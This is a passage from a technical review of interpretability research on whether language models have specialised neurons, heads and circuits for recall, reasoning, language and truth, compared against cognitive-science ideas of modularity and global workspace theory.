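This measure is usually called intersection over union or the Jaccard index. If two tasks each depend on 100 neurons and share 20 of them, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%, although each task shares a fifth of its neurons with the other. Differences in size also lower the score. A circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of 400 scores only 25%.

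Another approach is to ablate the components used for task A and measure how much accuracy the model loses on task B. If accuracy falls on A but not on B, the two tasks may depend on different components, but B could also be easier or have more backup components. The evidence is stronger if ablating B's components also lowers accuracy on B but not on A, a pattern called a double dissociation.

Cross-task faithfulness reverses this test. Researchers keep A's circuit, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the model's performance on B remains. As with ordinary faithfulness, a score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

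Two circuits can have low overlap but high cross-task faithfulness, or the reverse, because overlap counts every component equally. If the few edges they share carry most of the effect, each circuit can still do much of the other's task. Circuits that share nearly all their edges can still fail at each other's tasks if each lacks one edge that the other task needs.

### Disrupting recall and reasoning separately

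*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) looked for a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions, such as what the capital of France is, and 30 reasoning questions. In some reasoning questions, the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences. The researchers identified layers, heads and neurons that responded differently to the two kinds of question, then disabled them.

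| Components disabled | Recall accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

The table shows the pattern of a double dissociation, but the experiment used only 30 questions per ability. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a 15-point loss means four or five more wrong answers.

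The choice of questions is a bigger problem. A Chickasaw puzzle differs from a question about France in its length, format and vocabulary, so components that respond to the puzzle may be processing unfamiliar words or lists of translations rather than reasoning. Some questions are better matched, such as one that states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. But the model could answer this without reasoning, by recalling where Paris is or by copying the only continent in the prompt.

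Fartale and colleagues' cross-validated results don't fit well with their conclusion that early and middle layers mainly support recall and later ones support reasoning. Fifteen of the Qwen model's 28 layers were consistently specialised for recall, including layer 25, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 were specialised for reasoning. They also claim in the abstract that the pattern is consistent across Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, but the experiments they describe use only the Qwen model.

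In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) changed a model's weights instead of its activations. They ranked components of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss changes when the weights change in a given direction. Removing the low-curvature components consistently damaged factual recall and arithmetic, but the model could still do general logical reasoning and retrieve facts from text in the prompt.

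This is evidence that a model can lose stored facts and still draw conclusions from what it reads. The edit doesn't show the reverse, that logic can fail while recall survives. The edit also groups arithmetic with factual recall, perhaps because models memorise some results, such as 7 × 8 = 56.

### Better transfer than overlap

Hanna and colleagues compared language with other abilities in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Five tasks tested language in a narrow sense:

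- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing the right pronoun
- choosing between "never" and "ever"
- naming a category, as in "Roses are a type of"
- forming the singular or plural of an invented word

In the other five tasks, the model had to use language to identify an indirect object, track which object is in which box, give the colour of a listed object, complete a year so that a war ends after it starts, or name a country's capital. Only the last tests factual recall, although naming a category also requires some stored knowledge. Hanna and colleagues added the reverse task, naming the country of a given capital. None of the tasks tests whether the model can draw inferences from stated premises or judge whether a statement is true.

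For each task, they used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of every edge, then kept the smallest circuit that retained at least 85% of the model's performance. Average circuit size ranged from 0.7% of the model's edges for verb agreement to 3% for the colour task. The table gives the median results for pairs of different tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
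| Two language tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two other tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Nearly all the overlaps were higher than expected for randomly chosen edges. But the language tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with the other tasks, so there was no sign of a single language circuit. Even the two tasks about capitals, which are almost the reverse of each other, had an overlap of only 0.43.

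Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups better. Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them. The five language tasks formed one cluster, and the two tasks about capitals formed another. This suggests that factual recall uses a different mechanism from the other tasks, but both recall tasks concern the same relation, so the cluster may be specific to capitals.

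Circuits transferred poorly even within the groups. A typical language circuit retained only about 11% of the model's performance on another language task, compared with 1% on a task outside the group. This difference is evidence that language tasks have more in common with each other than with other tasks, but a mechanism that served language in general should transfer much better.

The overlap between groups doesn't come only from posing all the tasks in words. In Llama-3 8B, two tasks without ordinary language, arithmetic such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating a random token, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the language tasks.

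Every circuit also included all of the model's MLP layers. Removing the edges common to all circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. But because the analysis treats each MLP layer as one unit, it can't show whether different tasks use different neurons within the same layer.

### Separate neurons for four domains

Han and colleagues examined those neurons in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In a physical task, the model might have to say whether an iron chain sinks, and in a social task, how someone feels after losing a competition. Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers. They included a task for a given model only if that model got both prompts right in at least 60% of pairs.

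The researchers used attribution patching to rank the MLP neurons for each task and kept the top 0.1%, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per model. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Grouping the tasks by this overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

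They then ablated the neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The difference was significant in all six models. The table gives the results by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
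|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain accuracy loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

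The separation is also a matter of degree. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so most differ even between related tasks. Tasks from different domains share about 6%, which is still nearly 60 times as much as two random sets of this size would share.

The accuracy losses are large partly because counterfactual ablation pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered accuracy by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 14.9 within physical reasoning. Ablation with average values lowered it by only 8.0 and 1.8 points. Both losses were still larger than the 0.6 points lost in other domains, so the pattern remains, but the size of the effect depends on the ablation method.

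### Could the prompts explain the domains?

Prompts about physics mention objects and materials, and prompts about social situations mention people and feelings. The neurons might therefore reflect what the prompts are about instead of the kind of reasoning they require. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Han and colleagues first repeated the analysis with GPT-2 small, which can represent the meanings of such words but can't do most of the tasks. The model got both prompts right in 77% of pairs on the language tasks, but in only 3 to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. Tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks, which was barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on the model being able to do the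 tasks.

This control is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair, which left attribution patching little difference in behaviour to explain. The neuron rankings may have been mostly noise, which would lower the overlap between any two tasks. Larger models could still group the tasks by topic.

As the other control, which addresses topic directly, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using word counts, two kinds of word vector, and sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence). The groups based on sentence embeddings matched the four domains best, but their agreement score was only 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers accounted for each kind of similarity. However, the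 effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the other measures (0.38 to 0.47), so meaning probably explains a good part of the pattern.

### Where logic, recall and truth fit in

The formal reasoning domain combines nine arithmetic tasks, seven tasks on code and algorithms, and only four on logic. Han and colleagues group them because one network in the human brain responds to all of them. Only six of the 190 pairs within this domain compare two logic tasks, so the average is very weak evidence on whether inference has its own neurons. The weight-editing experiment by Merullo and colleagues suggests that arithmetic and logic belong in separate groups, since it damaged arithmetic and spared logical reasoning.

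No domain tests factual recall or the ability to judge whether a statement is true. Tasks that test other abilities do use stored knowledge, such as that sapphires are gems (in a language task) or that iron sinks (in a physical one).

Adding recall tasks alone would not settle the question, because Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. On the standard account, much of the lookup for "The Eiffel Tower is located in" happens earlier, at "Tower". The method would miss the neurons involved there and might find only those that help produce a city name.

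### Heads that several tasks share

The results for attention heads are different. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT-2 medium performs indirect object identification and a task about colours. A colour prompt might list an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and the model has to name the textbook's colour. In both tasks, the model has to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

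Path patching showed that the name task and the colour task use largely the same heads. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) ranked there for both. Some of these detect that a word has occurred before, and others copy the answer to the output. The tasks differ mainly in how the model selects the answer. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, while in the colour task, other heads direct them to the object the question is about.

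GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active on these questions but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the name circuit, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone.

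Different tasks don't always share components. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reasonably concludes that researchers shouldn't assume either way whether components are reused in a new setting.

These tasks don't test recall or logic, but shared heads may matter for both. One of GPT-2 small's copy-suppressing heads helps the model output a remembered fact instead of a false one in the prompt, and it is also part of the circuit for simple negation. A model could therefore look up facts with specialised neurons and still use general-purpose heads to select an answer. Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so their findings are compatible with this.

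### Choosing neurons by their activity

Neuroscientists often locate a brain network with a functional localizer, which subtracts activity during a control task from activity during the task of interest. The subtraction is meant to remove activity common to both tasks, leaving only what is specific to the task of interest (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025). AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2025. They selected neurons that responded differently to sentences than to lists of non-words, and setting these neurons to zero impaired performance on language tasks. Han and colleagues report that extending the method to reasoning gave mixed results.

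Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result for language. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer, so a method based on differences in activation tends to select them. Models are very sensitive to these neurons, so setting them to zero could damage performance even if they are not specific to language.

A follow-up by AlKhamissi's group, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), used a model whose training encourages units with similar functions to lie close together. Some units responded more to mathematical questions than to questions about other people's beliefs, by 0.54 standard deviations. The units chosen for reasoning about beliefs were much less selective, at 0.15. Han and colleagues point out that the follow-up did not test whether the two groups of units overlap or what causal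 role they play.

A neuron may also be more active for one kind of input yet have little effect on how the model handles it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes a disagreement over neurons in multilingual models that are more active for one human language. One group found that switching these neurons off impaired the model in that language, but Le and Li (2026) intervened on such neurons and found almost no language-specific effect. The same doubt applies to Fartale and colleagues' recall and reasoning components, which they first selected by activity.

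### Groups of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for specialisation at a much coarser level. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices in Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna models of about 7 billion parameters. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They also pruned each model separately for every dataset, removing the weights that mattered least, to see which matrices the dataset depended on. Combining the two gives a score for each skill and matrix:

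$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{datasets}} (\text{how often it needs the skill}) \times (\text{how much it needs the matrix})$$

Skills that depended on similar matrices formed groups, but these groups did not match categories from cognitive science such as memory or social cognition. The researchers also trained only the matrices associated with the skills in a dataset. This changed the weights more than training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the matrices worked best.

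Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are widely distributed, but their method would have trouble detecting localised skills because it links skills to matrices only through datasets. If every dataset that needs memory also needs reasoning, the two skills get similar scores even if the model uses different parts for each. The training result is also indirect evidence, since a matrix can be useful for learning a task without having been specialised for it before.

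### Why the studies disagree

The measured overlap between tasks depends heavily on the size of the unit being compared. The name and colour tasks share 78% of their most important heads in GPT-2 medium. In the newer models that Hanna and colleagues studied, these two tasks and the box-tracking task had an average overlap of 27% when the unit was an edge, meaning a connection between components. The change of models may explain part of the difference, but two tasks can also use the same heads and connect them differently. A weight matrix is a much larger unit, containing millions of numbers, so measuring it as a whole would hide any specialised neurons it serves.

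The threshold matters about as much. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The last column shows the approximate overlap of two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
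| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only a small part of the rise from 2.4% to 10.2%, so the less important neurons are more widely shared. They also affect behaviour, since ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B reduced accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the top 0.1%. Researchers who keep only the strongest neurons will therefore find more separation than those who try to include everything a task needs.

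The choice of tasks can also make components appear shared. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* found that heads selected on one task also affected another, but both tasks required "yes" or "no", so the heads may only have helped produce that kind of answer. In Han and colleagues' physical domain, seven of the nine tasks use the same template, two solved examples followed by a one-word label, which could account for some of the overlap within this domain.

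A better test of recall against inference would keep the format and the type of answer the same. One prompt could ask for the capital of a real country, and another could give two premises from which the capital of an invented country follows. A control prompt would state the invented country's capital, to separate inference from copying. If ablating the components for recall left inference intact, and ablating those for inference left both recall and copying intact, the topic and the type of answer could not explain the difference.

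## How far does the comparison with cognitive modules hold?

Whether language models have modules for recall, truth and logic depends partly on what counts as a module. Cognitive scientists use a strict definition and a looser one, and a component can easily meet the looser one without meeting the strict one.

### Two definitions

The strict definition comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists his nine features. The right-hand column explains them in simplified form.

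| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles only one kind of input or problem |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever it gets suitable input |
| Limited central accessibility | The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps |
| Fast processing | It produces results quickly |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere in the mind |
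| Shallow outputs | Its results are fairly simple, such as an object's shape |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuitry in the brain |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage to it causes typical, specific deficits |
| Characteristic development | It matures at a typical pace and in a typical order |

A module should have most of these features to an interesting extent. The Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual example of informational encapsulation. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The visual system apparently can't use what that person knows.

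According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor limited modules to relatively low-level systems, while evolutionary psychologists use a looser concept and think more of the mind is modular. Fodor did not think general memory, judgement or reasoning were modular, because they work on any subject and can draw on anything a person knows. By his standard, we wouldn't expect even people to have modules for recall, truth or logic.

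Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, base modularity on functional specialisation rather than automaticity and encapsulation. A part of a system is specialised in this sense if it contributes much more to one kind of task than to others. Neuroscientists often mean something similar when they call the brain modular.

A component can meet one definition without meeting the other. A component that only evaluates arguments, but is influenced by how believable their conclusions are, is specialised without being encapsulated. An attention head that copies any repeated word, whatever the text is about, is largely encapsulated because it uses little of what the model has stored, but it isn't specialised.

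### What a double dissociation can show

The main argument for specialisation is the double dissociation, from neuropsychology. If one patient with brain damage has lost the ability to do task A but not B, and another has lost the ability to do B but not A, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. The tasks must depend on the brain in at least partly different ways, but this alone doesn't show that each task has its own module.

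An invented network with five units shows how that step can fail:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for task A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Support for task B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The network succeeds at a task if its units' total support for that task is at least 10, and the intact network has 15 for each. Without units 1 and 2, it has 6 for A and 12 for B, so it fails only at A. Without units 4 and 5, it fails only at B. This is a double dissociation, although every unit supports both tasks and the units don't form two separate groups.

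In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut made a related objection using a network trained to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage in another impaired its reading of concrete words more, but the network had no separate component for either kind. Reading concrete words relied more on the connections that corrected a partly wrong meaning, because concrete words had more features of meaning to support one another. Plaut also found that equally large lesions in the same place could have different effects, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from a pair of individual patients.

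The year before, Martha Farah had questioned the assumption that when one part of a system is damaged, the others go on working normally. Researchers rely on this assumption when they infer a part's function from the effects of damage, but it may not hold in an interactive system. One of her examples was a network with some units for what things look like and others for what they do. Damage to the visual units also impaired knowledge of what living things do, because the other units had depended on support from the visual units.

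The language-model studies answer some of these objections. Han and colleagues tested many pairs of tasks in six models, so their result doesn't depend on a few selected lesions. Average accuracy was also similar across the four domains, between 81 and 85%, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the result. Plaut's concern about individual cases applies more to Fartale and colleagues' experiment on recall and reasoning, because it used one model and few questions.

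Neither study rules out a continuum like the one in the five-unit network. Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task, which would pick out the opposite ends of a continuum. The difference between domains shrank when they kept more neurons, as it would in the five-unit network, but it would also shrink if a model had real modules alongside many general-purpose neurons. Their cluster analysis grouped tasks rather than neurons, so it doesn't show whether the neurons fall into separate groups. Plotting each neuron's effect on two domains would show whether they do or are spread evenly between the two domains.

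Farah's objection is easier to test in a model than in a brain, because researchers can hold the undamaged parts fixed. *A Implies B* did this for every attention head outside the circuit, whereas Han and colleagues let later layers respond to the changed neurons. Their counterfactual ablation makes odd side effects less likely, but some of the lost accuracy could still come from changes in components they didn't ablate. Backup components can cause the opposite error by hiding what the ablated neurons normally do.

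### Applying the criteria to recall, truth and logic

Recall, the truth signal and logic are not very domain-specific. Truth directions learned from number comparisons also work for translations. Pandey found that many of the heads that respond to errors when a model judges a statement also do so when it answers a mistaken user. The heads that Nguyen and colleagues found for deduction also matter for general exam questions. The case for recall is somewhat stronger, because looking up an athlete's sport depends on a few early MLP layers at the name. But those layers contain thousands of neurons, which may also do unrelated work.

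Counting error detection as a domain would make the criterion much weaker, since almost any component is domain-specific if researchers can define the domain after seeing what the component does.

Belief bias is the clearest evidence against encapsulation. The believability of a conclusion should not affect whether an argument is judged valid, but it did affect the judgements of the Qwen and Gemma models. Recall isn't encapsulated either, because a false statement in the prompt can displace a memorised answer. The truth signal also depends on context, since a question placed before a statement can change the truth direction.

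An encapsulated component can contribute to an answer that other components also influence. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect of world knowledge on GPT-2 medium's syllogisms to heads outside the circuit they found. To test whether the circuit itself is encapsulated, a researcher could change only how believable the conclusion is and compare the outputs of the circuit's heads. If those outputs stayed the same while the model's answer changed, the circuit would be encapsulated even though the model's judgement isn't.

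All components of a transformer read from the same residual stream, so the architecture doesn't keep information about plausibility away from a circuit for logic. But each head responds only to certain directions in that stream, and training could produce a head that ignores plausibility. The architecture does guarantee one limited form of encapsulation, since the lookup at "Eiffel Tower" can't use anything that comes later in the prompt.

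Language models, like people, tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. This belief bias is evidence against a module for logic in Fodor's sense, but Fodor didn't expect human reasoning to be encapsulated either.

The evidence on characteristic breakdown is mixed. Merullo and colleagues' weight edit damaged factual recall and spared logical reasoning, but it also damaged arithmetic. Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths suggest that a model might still recall a fact after the main route to it is damaged. If all these routes serve only recall, recall could still be a module, with some redundancy. A better test would be to damage enough routes to make the facts unavailable, then check what else the model has lost.

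Some of Fodor's other features fit better. When a prompt is about Michael Jordan's country, some heads in Pythia-2.8b still promote "basketball", which resembles mandatory operation. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers also developed in a characteristic order, learning facts before they began to separate true from false, though the two phases overlapped in Pythia-6.9B. Speed is of little use for the comparison, because every prediction passes through the same number of layers.

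On the looser definition, selective ablation is good evidence that models have some specialised parts. But Han and colleagues' evidence concerns language and broad kinds of reasoning. For recall and inference, the only evidence is Fartale and colleagues' small experiment and Merullo and colleagues' dissociation in one direction. No comparable experiment has tested the truth signal against recall or inference.

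### Do brains and models converge?

In 2024, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues proposed that language models might need some of the same divisions as the human brain. They distinguished formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Making a verb agree with its subject takes formal competence. Following an argument or working out what someone wants also takes reasoning and knowledge.

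In people, these abilities depend on largely different brain networks, and damage to the language network can leave formal reasoning intact. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models that use language as people do could also require separate mechanisms.

Han and colleagues claim to have found a finer version of this separation. They object that "functional" competence combines several abilities that the brain handles in different networks, and chose their reasoning domains to match those networks. Ablating the language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the models' reasoning. Ablating the neurons for physical reasoning made the models state wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although many language neurons were also in early layers. Any modules would therefore be interleaved,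 unlike separate regions of the brain.

One explanation for why brains and language models both specialise starts with energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy and can save some by keeping most neurons inactive, which specialisation makes easier. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons in this way, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation.

Han and colleagues instead propose that specialisation prevents interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to combine deduction with reasoning about motives and bullets. If the same neurons represented all of this, the representations could interfere with one another. A training update that improved one ability might also damage another that used the same neurons.

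Han and colleagues compare their finding to convergent evolution, as when birds and bats evolved wings separately. That comparison requires the two systems to develop independently, but language models learn from text that people wrote. The text may reflect divisions in human thought, which models may have learned from it. The prompt controls only partly address this, because similarity in meaning explained a good part of the neuron overlap. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that neuroscientists have not directly tested many of the 46 tasks against brain responses.

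Some evidence comes from networks that don't learn from text. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues found that image-recognition networks trained on both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. But the researchers chose the two tasks, so human categories were part of this training too.

Testing the interference explanation requires a training experiment. Researchers could train some small models on texts that require two kinds of reasoning at once, and others on texts that require only one at a time. If interference during processing causes specialisation, the first group should develop more separate neurons for the two kinds of reasoning.

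### Parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that models develop structures analogous to three levels of human understanding. A model can unify different descriptions of the same thing in one feature, link features into facts, and replace many memorised cases with a circuit that captures the principle behind them. But Beckmann and Queloz conclude that this understanding remains radically different from ours, because models rely on parallel mechanisms.

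A language model can reach the same answer by several routes at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by two routes, and Pythia-2.8b's answer about the Colosseum combines four kinds of contribution. It isn't clear that this makes models radically unlike people. A person may remember that 7 × 8 is 56 and also be able to work it out, and the brain can sometimes compensate for damage. The more important difference may be in how the routes combine. In the Colosseum example, partial evidence adds up even though some components promote wrong answers. Comparing this with human recall would require evidence about how people combine several routes to the same answer.

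Parallel mechanisms are also compatible with Han and colleagues' results, since several routes to an answer could all use neurons specialised for the same domain. Such mechanisms are harder to reconcile with the idea that each ability has a single circuit and would be lost without it.

### A shared workspace

If models have specialised parts, these parts need a way to exchange results. Global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in people, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The paper takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

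They used the Jacobian lens, the tool that Davide and Collovà applied to Minerva. For each layer $\ell$, it averages how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at one position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

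By construction, the J-space should affect what a model reports. More surprisingly, it also carries intermediate steps the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 first has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

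Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than other directions that carry the same information. They used a probe to find a direction for each intermediate answer, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, or only 6% when they held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

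Other tests concern broadcast, the theory's term for making information available to many processes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method produced the predicted answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was weakly present in the J-space. The weights of the middle MLP layers also amplified J-space directions roughly ten times as much as random directions.

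The model can use some information without passing it through the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Sonnet 4.5 reported that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model used the number of characters in a line to decide where to break the text, but this count appeared in the J-space only when a question required it. This resembles Fodor's limited central accessibility, because the model can use the count without making it available for other purposes.

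The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a range of layers. When they used the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and grammar judgements were almost unaffected.

The ablation barely changed accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, accuracy fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues describe one-step recall as automatic, but this may hold only when the prompt offers the answer as an option. The ablation didn't remove words the model was about to write, but it could have removed the answer at earlier positions, so the drop on TriviaQA doesn't show which stage of recall failed.

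Their distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is also partly circular. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found encapsulated modules outside the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out another difference from the brain. The form of workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry other information. They still regard the finding as a landmark because it gives researchers a version of the theory they can test by intervention.

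Dehaene and Naccache also looked for ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by blending the input vectors of two country names. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply to one country or the other. The full activations also showed this switch, though it developed somewhat faster in the J-space, so it isn't unique to the proposed workspace.

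The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, though Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The J-space alone doesn't show that specialised processors use it, because a model without modules could also have a shared format for intermediate results. Researchers could test this directly on open-weight models by finding the neurons for several domains with Han and colleagues' method, then measuring whether those neurons write to and read from the same J-space directions.
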